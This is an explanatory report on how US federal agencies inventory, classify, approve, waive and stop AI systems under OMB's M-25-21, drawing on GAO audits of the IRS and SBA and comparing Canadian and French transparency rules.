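# Continuing oversight of AI systems used by government agencies

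## What agencies use AI for, and who is meant to watch them

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, draft clinical notes, match faces and rank tips from the public. An agency normally tests and approves such a system once, before using it. Continuing oversight means that people inside and outside the agency keep checking the system after approval, while it runs, and that somebody can order it corrected or shut down. In the United States this work falls to Congress, the courts, the public and several audit bodies. Most of their methods were developed for decisions that human officials made one at a time.

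### How much AI the federal government uses

The usual measure of federal agencies' AI use is the AI inventory, a list of AI uses that each agency must compile every year and, with exceptions, publish. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI rules for federal agencies, combines the lists. Its combined inventory for 2025, last updated in April 2026, has 3,611 entries, 445 of which agencies rated "high-impact", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

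Each entry is a use case, meaning one specific purpose for which an agency uses an AI system. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) makes this the unit of counting, so one product can appear many times. Versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant account for 102 entries. OMB tells agencies to list uses in development, in pilots and in operation, and to keep a retired use on the list for one more year. Among entries that gave a stage, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% were still in development or pilots. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put retired uses at roughly 9%, which leaves about a third in operation. The count omits the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic research, and agencies may report common office uses,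 such as summarizing a long document, as a group.

Published growth figures differ because they use different totals for 2024. Government Executive gives an increase of 105%, measured from an early total of 1,757 uses. Several agencies had missed that year's deadline, and FedScoop reported that the updated 2024 list has 2,133 uses, which makes the increase 69%. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, say the newer list includes many plans to hand sensitive government functions to AI. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, more than a quarter of the whole rise, and a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed how it reports uses, with no major change in its actual use.

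*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum by OMB's director, defines AI as high-impact when an agency uses its output as a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for certain listed purposes, including deciding who gets a federal benefit, identifying criminal suspects and diagnosing patients. Having a human review the output at the end of the process does not by itself remove the label. High-impact AI must meet the minimum risk practices, which include testing, monitoring and appeals.

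The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) rated 215 of its uses high-impact, nearly half the federal total. One is Ambient AI Scribe, which records a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the clinical note. About 4,000 VA staff use it, according to GovCIO's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*. The VA did not rate VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat high-impact, though staff may use these general chat tools for work involving patient information. The department's Office of Inspector General found that VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility (VA OIG, 2026).

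The phrase "principal basis" leaves a lot of room for that sort of judgment. Brookings found that agencies took 32 uses out of the riskier category between 2024 and 2025, including machine learning that sorts threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the line is hard to draw because AI in high-stakes work usually informs a person who then acts. It would be much easier to establish whether the AI plays any part in a decision.

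### Who does the watching

Congress writes the laws that agencies act under, funds the agencies, and can call officials to hearings or demand documents. Courts review an agency's decision when a person or company sues over it. They normally base their review on the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided. Members of the public can read the inventories, request records, appeal decisions that affect them, and complain to reporters or their representatives.

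Two sets of professional auditors work alongside them. An inspector general heads a watchdog office inside an agency, audits and investigates that agency, and reports to its head and to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch on Congress's behalf. All of them can press the same agency. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the inspector general of the Small Business Administration wanted an AI governance board, a strategy for generative AI and better classification of high-impact uses. GAO and Congress had already criticized that agency over AI. GAO also examines OMB's own instructions to agencies, as in *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026).

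Political scientists distinguish two styles of oversight, which McCubbins and Schwartz named in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, the overseer examines agencies routinely, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, the overseer responds when a whistleblower, an interest group or a constituent complains. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* recounts that scholars first used the distinction to defend Congress, arguing that it had not abandoned its duty by monitoring agencies so little but preferred to let others spend the time and energy.

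Fire-alarm oversight depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. A veteran may well know that the VA has denied a valid claim, but neither the veteran nor the member of Congress who receives the complaint can tell whether wrongful denials across the country have more than doubled since the spring.

Patrols of an AI system can be audits or monitoring. In an audit, someone who does not run the system examines evidence against stated criteria. Monitoring is repeated measurement of a running system, usually by the people who run it. Vought requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI in a way that can detect changes to the system, its data or its setting after launch. Oversight needs both audits and monitoring, because an agency that monitors its own system is judging its own work, and an auditor who visits every few years misses most of what happens in between.

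### Why one approval is not enough

A hypothetical benefits system decides 20,000 claims a week and wrongly denies 2% of them, which is 400 people. The agency tests the system, accepts that rate and approves it. In week 10 the vendor installs an update, and the rate of wrongful denials rises to 5%, or 1,000 people a week. Even if the original approval was sound, the system now wrongly denies 600 more people each week, or 6,000 over ten weeks. The letters and the system's entry in the inventory look the same as before, and a judge who hears one claimant's case sees only that person's denial.

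Agencies are exposed to this kind of change because so much of their AI comes from outside suppliers. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave details, according to Brookings. Politics can also force a change. Anthropic's Claude model appeared 25 times in the 2025 inventory. After the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration ordered agencies to stop using its software, Government Executive reported. An agency that switches to another company's model for the same use has a system that its earlier tests did not cover. Even without an update, performance can decline because the applicants, the staff or the world have changed, which engineers call drift.

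Different caseworkers make different mistakes, so a claimant who reapplies may get a better result, whereas a flawed model repeats the same error in every case that triggers it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, points out that software that treats identical cases identically could remove arbitrary differences between officials. It could do so only while the software is right. Speed also makes errors harder to undo, since AI may let an agency finish acting before a court can stop it. People would then have to seek a remedy, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, note that such remedies are especially hard to win against the federal government.

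The same three legal scholars describe government staff as a safeguard, though few people list them as one. Officials can refuse unlawful orders. The law protects those who refuse, a later president's prosecutors may pursue those who comply, and most people have things they will not do. Officials can also tell the public what the government is hiding, as insiders did with the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. By default an AI system does neither, because its makers will build it to obey and to keep the government's secrets. Rozenshtein adds less dramatic forms of resistance, such as a civil servant delaying a directive or quietly misreading it.

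This is partly a forecast, since O'Keefe and colleagues grant that AI has yet to transform how the executive branch works. Their warning is about AI's default behavior, which designers could change. For instance, they ask whether a system could report abuses to Congress automatically. A vendor can refuse to allow certain uses of its software, as Anthropic did, but the government responded by ordering agencies to stop using its products. A vendor can't block uses of a model that has been downloaded. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 to classify federal employees' replies to a mass email, and Rozenshtein observes that Meta had no way to prevent it.

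Staff cuts are also eliminating some human review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, as saying of human review, "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas would give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor the networks continuously. That could catch an intruder or a runaway program, but not the benefits system in week 10, which is acting within its privileges. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop.

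### The capability-accountability trap

Delay hurts claimants, as error does, and the case for government AI is strongest where it could reduce delay. According to GovCIO, the VA wants to process some first claims from people leaving military service in five days or fewer, down from more than 45. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves each user about two hours a week. The first figure is a target and the second is an official's estimate, so they show what agencies hope for more than what they have achieved. But the hope is reasonable, and the people who worry most about AI in the executive branch share some of it. Rozenshtein, for example, expects faster service, better compliance and less bias, and thinks government should use the technology.

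Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls the underlying difficulty the "capability-accountability trap". Government takes on experts and technology to solve complicated problems, but the more it takes on, the less courts, Congress and voters can follow what it does, which weakens their control. Capability means the power to process information, coordinate and act on the scale a problem demands. Accountability means democratic control together with legal limits on arbitrary power. The link between them is "scrutability", or whether outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it.

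Caputo argues that procedures added over the years each made particular agency decisions easier to review, but together made government slower and harder to understand. Caputo traces the problem to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads. Judges could not calculate a "just and reasonable" freight rate, so by 1913 the Supreme Court asked only whether the commission had enough evidence on its record and had followed proper procedures. Later generations added more records, reasons and disclosure. Caputo cites a recent revision of the air quality standard for fine particles, which took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number.

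The Supreme Court has recently tried another way out of this trap. In 2024 it ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of the law, and in June 2026 it overruled the precedent that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. In Caputo's reading, the Court wants a government that people can understand and is getting it by making government simpler and less capable. Many lawyers would give a more political explanation, and Caputo concedes that the history emphasizes technology and does not fully develop the politics. Even so, the trap is a fair description of the problem an overseer of the benefits system faces.

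AI could make the trap worse. Brookings points out that an administrator can trace an ordinary database query step by step, while the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce. Caputo thinks AI can also help the overseers, by letting a judge or a committee's staff question an enormous record with little effort. To enable this, Caputo would have agencies keep a standing file on each system, go back through public process when an update effectively amends the rule the system applies, and earn deference from the courts by passing audits. Such a tool can work only with what somebody wrote down. It could find the jump in the benefits system within minutes if the agency had logged its denials each week, rechecked a sample of them for mistakes, and noted the date of the vendor's update.

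## The officials inside an agency who approve, waive and stop an AI system

Somebody in the agency would have to approve the hypothetical benefits system before it decided its first claim, and somebody would have to switch it off after the faulty update in week 10. Vought assigns both jobs in the April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, which replaced a similar one from the Biden administration. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the minimum risk practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it.

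### The officer, the board and the council

Each agency head must name a Chief AI Officer. This can be an official who already runs the agency's computers or data, if they have significant expertise in AI. The officer promotes AI within the agency, keeps the AI inventory, sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, and oversees compliance with the safeguards.

Large agencies must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary chairs it, the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair, and officials responsible for law, budgets, privacy and civil rights have seats. The board coordinates AI policy, but the memorandum does not require it to approve individual systems. OMB chairs a Chief AI Officer Council, where officers from the large agencies share templates and coordinate their work. The council's listed duties do not include reviewing agencies' decisions about individual systems,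 and it will end in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide reach in federal laws, executive orders and guidance, and ten executive branch groups that oversee AI or advise on it. Some of the requirements have little to do with restraining AI, such as the General Services Administration's duty to create an AI Center of Excellence, so the count is a poor guide to how closely anyone checks a given system. How closely the benefits system is checked depends mostly on what a few people inside the agency decide.

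### From classification to signature

The memorandum's presumption covers the benefits system, but an official can find that the system does not meet the definition, perhaps because caseworkers make the real decision and the AI only advises them. The official must put that finding in writing for the Chief AI Officer, who can reverse it at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the finding and its justification, though OMB's list of inventory fields for 2025 has no field for the justification.

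Seven practices apply to a high-impact system, two of them before launch. The agency must test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If the vendor keeps its code and model secret, the agency can send the system test cases and study the answers, or it can give the vendor test data and receive the results, in which case the vendor tests its own product.

The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and its benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system must review the assessment and point out gaps. The reviewer's comments then go to the official who accepts the risk and signs.

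The other five practices apply mainly while the system runs. The agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, ensure that humans can oversee it and intervene, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and let users and the public send feedback. Many of these duties have qualifiers. Agencies must test and review a running system "where feasible", have a fail-safe "when practicable" and offer appeals "when appropriate". Staffing can weaken these duties further. For example, an Agriculture Department official told Will that human review had become untenable.

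The signature is the most important part of this process because it attaches a person's name to the decision. The memorandum calls for officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the mission's outcome. For the benefits system, that would probably be the head of the claims program, who is also under pressure to clear the backlog. The independent reviewer can object, but the memorandum gives the reviewer no power to block the launch.

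### Waivers, pilots and the order to stop

A Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the practices for a specific use. The officer must first assess the system's risks in its setting and determine in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The benefits agency might argue, for example, that suspending the system until a reviewer was free would leave thousands of people waiting for money.

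The officer cannot delegate the decision to grant a waiver. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the justification and evidence, and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary. If it withholds the AI use from the public inventory, it must still disclose the number of such uses and how many practices it has waived for each. These requirements constrain the officer, but no one outside the agency has to approve a waiver before it takes effect.

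A pilot is exempt from the practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified it. The agency should still let people opt in or out where possible, and apply the practices "where practicable". The memorandum sets no maximum length or number of people for a pilot. A two-month trial of the benefits system in one office would easily count as limited, but a year-long trial across six states might not.

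An agency that has not met the minimum practices for a high-impact use must "safely discontinue" it. The memorandum also requires agencies to have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level, and to stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risk. It gives no error rate at which an agency must suspend a system or stop using it. In week 10 the benefits agency could have all its documents in order while the system wrongly denied 1,000 people a week, and officials would have to judge whether that was bad enough to stop. Agencies and their Chief AI Officers share responsibility for ending non-compliant uses, but the memorandum does not specify whose decision stands if the head of the claims program objects.

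The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who discovered that the agency had skipped its tests could complain but could not claim a right to a tested system under the memorandum. The memorandum also does not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence, military command and weapons systems. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum risk practices altogether.

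### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives the fullest account of the deadline, and its reporters contacted 28 agencies. The VA told FedScoop that it had complied. The department filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to development, which took them outside the requirements. The fields contain the VA's own answers, many of them multiple choice, so they show that the department went through the list but not how well it did the work.

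Smaller agencies gave less consistent accounts. The Department of Labor listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and said it had paused or discontinued anything that did not meet the requirements. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring protocols still in progress and no completed independent review. The stop rule should have applied unless NASA had a waiver or was running a pilot. The State Department retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for the other two. The General Services Administration had not terminated any uses, and its inventory did not sort them by risk. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses.

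The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with an AI records management system, and had not yet met all the requirements for its one remaining deployed high-impact use. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists a newer version of the file, dated May 4. These decisions may well have been right, since a general office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But their timing meant that the agencies no longer had to show compliance for those uses.

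Energy also had one of the few waivers FedScoop found. The department's Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review of an AI tool that Los Alamos National Laboratory uses to search documents for lessons learned. Energy had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need the waiver.

The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services posted no update and did not answer FedScoop. Homeland Security, which had some of the most contentious systems, had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. In January, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that matches faces and fingerprints to government records. ICE had not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring protocols, or set up a fail-safe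 or an appeal process.

Homeland Security finally updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses. But Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE moved a license plate tool back to a pilot, though the department had listed it as operational since September 2025, and deleted the tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress".

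OMB's form helps explain the missing entries, because it requires the safeguard fields only for deployed, high-impact uses. An agency that downgrades a use or calls it a pilot no longer has to report the information others would need to check the change.

The July update also had some better news. The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact, although it listed an appeal process as not applicable. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated noncitizens living in the community from one to five, with higher scores for those who might abscond. FedScoop reported no official reason, so it is hard to credit the stop rule for the retirement. The update also did not explain on what basis the department had kept other tools running between April and July.

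Justice had still posted no update in August. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the FBI had 139 approved uses, up from 50 in its January inventory. In January, none of its nine deployed high-impact uses had completed the required practices, and MeriTalk reported that other parts of the department were similar. The FBI's Chief AI Officer, Katie Noyes, said that an AI review board handles testing for every use and that some go back "to the drawing board", so the FBI may be turning systems down without the public knowing. The FBI says the new approvals will appear in the next annual inventory.

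### How much depends on the label

FedScoop reported that agencies across the government placed 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". Homeland Security's January inventory alone had 46 such entries. The department usually reasoned that the AI supported a decision but was not its principal basis. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls it a fallacy to withhold the high-impact label because a human reviews the output. Froude works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, but the memorandum's rule on human review supports the point.

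Agencies differ widely in the share of their AI uses they classify as high impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found two such uses among nearly 450 at the Department of Health and Human Services, neither of them deployed. The share was 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 36% at the Justice Department. In 2024 the health department had put four uses in the riskier group, including a Palantir system that organizes information about children separated from their parents. A year later it decided, in a published justification of about two sentences, that this system only extracts data from scanned notices. That may be accurate, but an error in the data could still delay a family's reunion.

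In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, made a more careful version of the argument. Its memo, covered in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), advises that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, even though employment decisions are on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the data, examines the logic and then adopts the result, the official's review justifies the decision. An OPM official said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating all hiring AI as high-impact.

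That is sound if officials do the review. An official who reads 200 AI summaries in a morning and agrees with every one probably isn't reviewing them. An agency could check by recording how often officials overrule the AI and by having someone reassess a sample of applicants without seeing its recommendations. But the memorandum requires this kind of monitoring only after an agency has accepted the high-impact label. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, raised a related objection, telling FedScoop that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still escape the safeguards.

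New York City has tried a similar threshold on private employers. Its law requires them to audit automated hiring software for bias if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human decisions, but employers judge for themselves whether it does. Just Security's *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails* cites a Cornell study of 391 employers, fewer than 5% of which had posted an audit. The researchers attributed the low rate to that discretion. Federal agencies at least have to record their decisions and answer to OMB, so the New York result may overstate the problem for them.

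### One officer with two jobs

A 2024 Just Security article on the Biden-era memorandum, which gave Chief AI Officers similar powers, warned that putting both implementation and oversight in one office could create a single point of failure. A chief information officer who also serves as Chief AI Officer has a conflict, since one job is to modernize the agency's technology and the other is to ask whether a new system is needed. The article recommended a separate Chief AI Officer in agencies that invest heavily in AI, such as Justice and the health department.

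Both departments were among those that posted no update in April 2026. The health department may have had little to add, as neither of its high-impact uses was deployed, but Justice had no such excuse. A separate position may still be worth having, but it does little if the officer lacks staff or the support of the agency's leaders. When Homeland Security first sought money for its Chief AI Officer's office, it asked for $9.9 million in a budget request of $107 billion.

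The same department has since given its Chief AI Officer more power to grant exceptions. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer needs no review from the privacy or civil rights offices, that Congress and the public get no notice, and that waivers have no expiration date.

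The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting and yearly certification requirements should still apply when the officer waives a minimum risk practice. The department's own bans are less protected because OMB's waiver rules do not cover them.

### The Pentagon's arrangement

M-25-21 applies to the Department of Defense's ordinary systems, though the department does not have to publish an inventory. The department's own Responsible AI policy also covers military systems. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the department had 378 AI use cases as of February. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads AI adoption across the department and oversees Responsible AI, while the military services and defense agencies do most of the work.

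DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now sits under the head of research and engineering. The deputy secretary's memo presented the move as a way to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). A January 2026 strategy set new timelines for AI development and redefined Responsible AI to mean, among other things, using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

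*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. Three people cannot follow 378 uses closely, even if the military services do most of the checking. GAO recommended that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer address these staffing needs and set roles and a meeting schedule for the forum where officials settle Responsible AI problems. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

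### Keeping the duty close to the system

Many duties can reasonably stay with the people who run a system, because they have its logs, know what a normal week looks like and can switch it off the same afternoon. Just Security, despite its criticism, says benefits adjudicators are best placed to explain how AI might bias their decisions. If a distant office had to approve every change, the claims program would be slower to fix a bad update, and its head could blame the approvers when something went wrong.

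This supports leaving testing, monitoring and repairs with the program. It is a weaker argument for letting the same chain of command decide whether the safeguards apply and when to grant exceptions, because those decisions come up less often and someone outside the program could make them after looking at how staff use the AI's output.

An audit unit inside the agency but separate from the program is a possible compromise. Caputo would have courts defer to agencies that pass audits, which gives agencies a reason to pay for such a unit. The audits would test quality, fairness and accuracy, and Caputo expects the cost to be manageable because one evaluation of a system can often support many decisions. For the benefits system, auditors could recheck a sample of denials every month and apply the results to 80,000 or more claims.

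Such a unit would still work for the agency it audits. By 2024, Homeland Security's internal civil rights office had gone more than a decade without publishing an impact assessment of the department's operations. Just Security blamed failures there and in the department's privacy office on weak support from leaders, weak investigative powers and poor access to operational decisions. An AI audit unit with the same weaknesses would probably do no better. The reward Caputo proposes would also be weakest where lawsuits are rare. People seldom sue over a tool that sorts tips for the FBI, for example, because they seldom learn that it has affected them. For tools like that, the unit would need a guaranteed right to the system's records, and someone outside the agency would need to read the unit's reports.

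## What the public can see and contest: inventories, information requests and appeals

People outside an agency can question an AI system only if they know it exists, and they can find out about most federal systems from the agency's AI inventory. An executive order first required these inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. An entry describes a system in general but doesn't cover individual decisions, so someone who wants to contest a decision has to rely on the denial letter, the appeal process and requests for records.

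### How a use gets onto the list

Section 7225 of the U.S. *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) directs OMB to require each agency to keep an inventory of its current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies and make it available to the public. Agencies must publish the inventory only "to the extent practicable" and may protect private, law enforcement and national security information. The act exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

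The legal duty to publish inventories will soon expire. The act became law in December 2022 with a five-year limit on the inventories, and GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* puts the end of the requirement in 2027. OMB's guidance has no end date, so agencies will probably keep publishing. But from 2028 the inventories would depend on an executive order and an OMB memorandum, and a president could withdraw both without Congress. Congress could remove the five-year limit with one short amendment.

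For the 2025 inventories, OMB let agencies report uses as a group only if the uses were on a list of 20 common office uses and were not high-impact. Every other use needed its own entry, including AI that a contractor had developed, and OMB told agencies to include a use when in doubt. Agencies had to send their inventories to OMB by December 22, 2025, and post a public version on their websites by January 28, 2026.

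Agencies leave components of national security systems and most research out of their inventories, though they must list research AI that already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals. An agency can also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy. The grounds include the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request government records. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest of the entry. It may not withhold a use because the tool is internal, or to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or mistakes. These rules are sensible, but each agency applies them to itself. OMB receives the withheld entries and can question an agency's decision, but members of the public can't object to the omission of a system they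 have never heard of.

### What an entry contains

OMB's form has 23 general fields, though agencies don't have to fill in all of them for every use. The entry for the hypothetical benefits system would show which office uses it, who sold it, when it went into operation, what problem it is meant to solve and what data went into it. Because the system is high-impact and deployed, the agency would also have to answer nine questions about safeguards, seven of them multiple choice.

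One of those questions is whether the agency has a process for ongoing monitoring. The benefits agency could truthfully answer yes before and after the faulty update in week 10. The form has no field for the error rate, the number of people affected or the date of the last change.

The 2024 form required agencies to report more of what a claimant would want to know, including whether people received reasonable notice of the AI, whether they could opt out, whether the system could act without a human, and whether it performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. The administration dropped these four questions for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. It added others, including the vendor's name and a link to any published privacy assessment. The new questions are useful to a reporter or a competing vendor, but they don't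 make up for the loss to claimants.

Agencies also leave many of the remaining fields blank. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That share may have fallen since, because agencies were still updating their entries around the April 2026 deadline. The written descriptions are typically a single sentence (Schneier on Security, *AI Use by the US Government*, 2026). Sorelle Friedler, the former Biden administration adviser, told FedScoop that the VA's 2024 entries explained how the department protected veterans from inappropriate uses, but that the 2025 release had less detail. Friedler acknowledged that the VA might be taking the same care without publishing it.

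Outsiders also have trouble following a system from year to year. Each use is supposed to have a permanent ID number, but OMB lets agencies remove the numbers from the public version, and some agencies don't maintain them at all. Brookings had to match uses by agency and name, and succeeded for a little over 1,000 of them. If an agency renames a system, it may look as if one use ended and another began. Publishing the ID numbers would cost almost nothing and would make it much easier to see when an agency had changed a system's risk label or erased its answers.

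### What GAO found when it checked the lists

In 2023, GAO examined the early inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 uses of AI in total, and 15 of those 20 supplied incomplete or inaccurate data. Some omitted required facts, such as a use's stage of development, and two listed items they later decided were not AI. OMB has since rewritten its instructions, so two reports from 2026, on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Small Business Administration (SBA), are better evidence of current problems with the inventories.

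The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in August 2022, according to GAO. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, so the public could expect to see about half. GAO then published a supplement, GAO (2026), detailing 57 uses that the IRS could make public.

GAO found at least one problem in 62 of the entries. More than a quarter of all uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. In one case, the IRS had built a tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units had begun using it to select returns they suspected of noncompliance. The IRS listed all three uses in a single entry. IRS officials defended this because the uses had a similar goal, while GAO wanted separate entries because each use might carry different risks. GAO has the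 better argument, since the high-impact label depends on how staff use a tool, and a single entry that covers both harmless and high-impact uses could conceal the high-impact ones.

Some uses were missing altogether. The IRS's Criminal Investigation unit had several contractor-supplied AI tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases. Officials there knew about the agency's AI rules but had not realized the rules covered contracted tools. They also said they might have left the tools out because an entry would reveal information to people outside law enforcement.

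Police have a serious reason to keep their methods secret, because a suspect who knows which websites investigators search can avoid them. GAO suggested putting a general description in the main inventory and the details in a separate, restricted one. The case for secrecy was weaker here because the tools were missing from the internal inventory, which the public never sees. The unit was keeping them from the IRS's own AI governance staff, who can't check whether a tool has the required safeguards if they don't know about it. The unit told GAO that it planned to add seven uses.

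The IRS also omitted AI uses that its officials did not know about. For example, it paid ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology, but the officials responsible for the contract did not know that the service used AI. The agency had not searched its existing contracts for AI, which would have meant going through thousands of documents. Staff cuts made these problems worse. The AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025, stopped its quality reviews and began accepting partial entries because it considered them better than none. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and its February 2026 policy explains how the rules apply to outside suppliers and law enforcement tools.

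The SBA published no AI inventory for 2021 through 2024. For the first three of those years, officials believed the agency had no AI uses to report because they had looked only within the chief information officer's office. They missed a machine learning tool that picked out pandemic loans for human review to help catch fraud. Loan applicants therefore could not have learned about the tool from an inventory. MeriTalk reported that, in an earlier review, SBA officials told GAO the agency had never had any AI use cases, although it had mentioned its use of AI in press releases.

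By 2024 the agency had an internal list of 21 AI uses and had promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but it never did. When GAO asked why, officials couldn't answer because nobody had documented the decisions and the responsible staff had left.

The SBA, which had earlier failed to list a tool that it was using, published its first public inventory on March 12, 2026. The inventory gave 2025 operational dates for all seven uses it listed, but officials told GAO that the projects were at an early stage and had no end users yet. GAO recommended that the SBA write procedures for its inventory. The SBA agreed, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open after publishing its report in May 2026.

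Neither agency is typical, because the SBA is unusually bad at keeping its inventory and GAO examined the IRS during a year of exceptional staff losses. But GAO needed internal files and interviews to find most of these errors, so the public could not have found them by reading the published lists. Other agencies' inventories may have similar gaps that no one has looked for.

### Canada and France

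Canada started a public registry of government AI uses in 2025 that resembles the American inventory. The more important difference from the United States is an older federal directive on automated systems that make administrative decisions about people. According to Schneier on Security, the directive requires a transparent process for scoring a system's risk and assessing its impact, with a detailed explanation of risks and benefits. Departments must also consult certain stakeholders, starting when they first conceive of the use.

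US policy also requires an impact assessment for high-impact AI, but the American inventory includes only a multiple-choice answer on whether the agency completed it and a short description of possible impacts. If the benefits system were Canadian, a citizen could see how risky the department considered it and why, but would have less opportunity to respond because the directive doesn't require a public comment period. The essay recommends adding one and making departments answer the comments before they begin sensitive uses.

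France instead starts from the individual decision. Its Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires the government to tell people when it has used an algorithm to automate an administrative decision that affects them. They can appeal to a human reviewer, and anyone can request the algorithm under public records law. A French claimant would therefore learn about the system from the agency, while an American claimant would have to think to look for it in a spreadsheet.

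The essay calls the French law arguably the international gold standard. That judgment concerns what the law requires, and French and Canadian agencies may ignore their duties as often as American ones do. A notice or an assessment written before launch also would not reveal that a system had become less accurate in week 10. To reveal that, the agency would have to publish results while the system was running.

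### What a denied claimant can learn and contest

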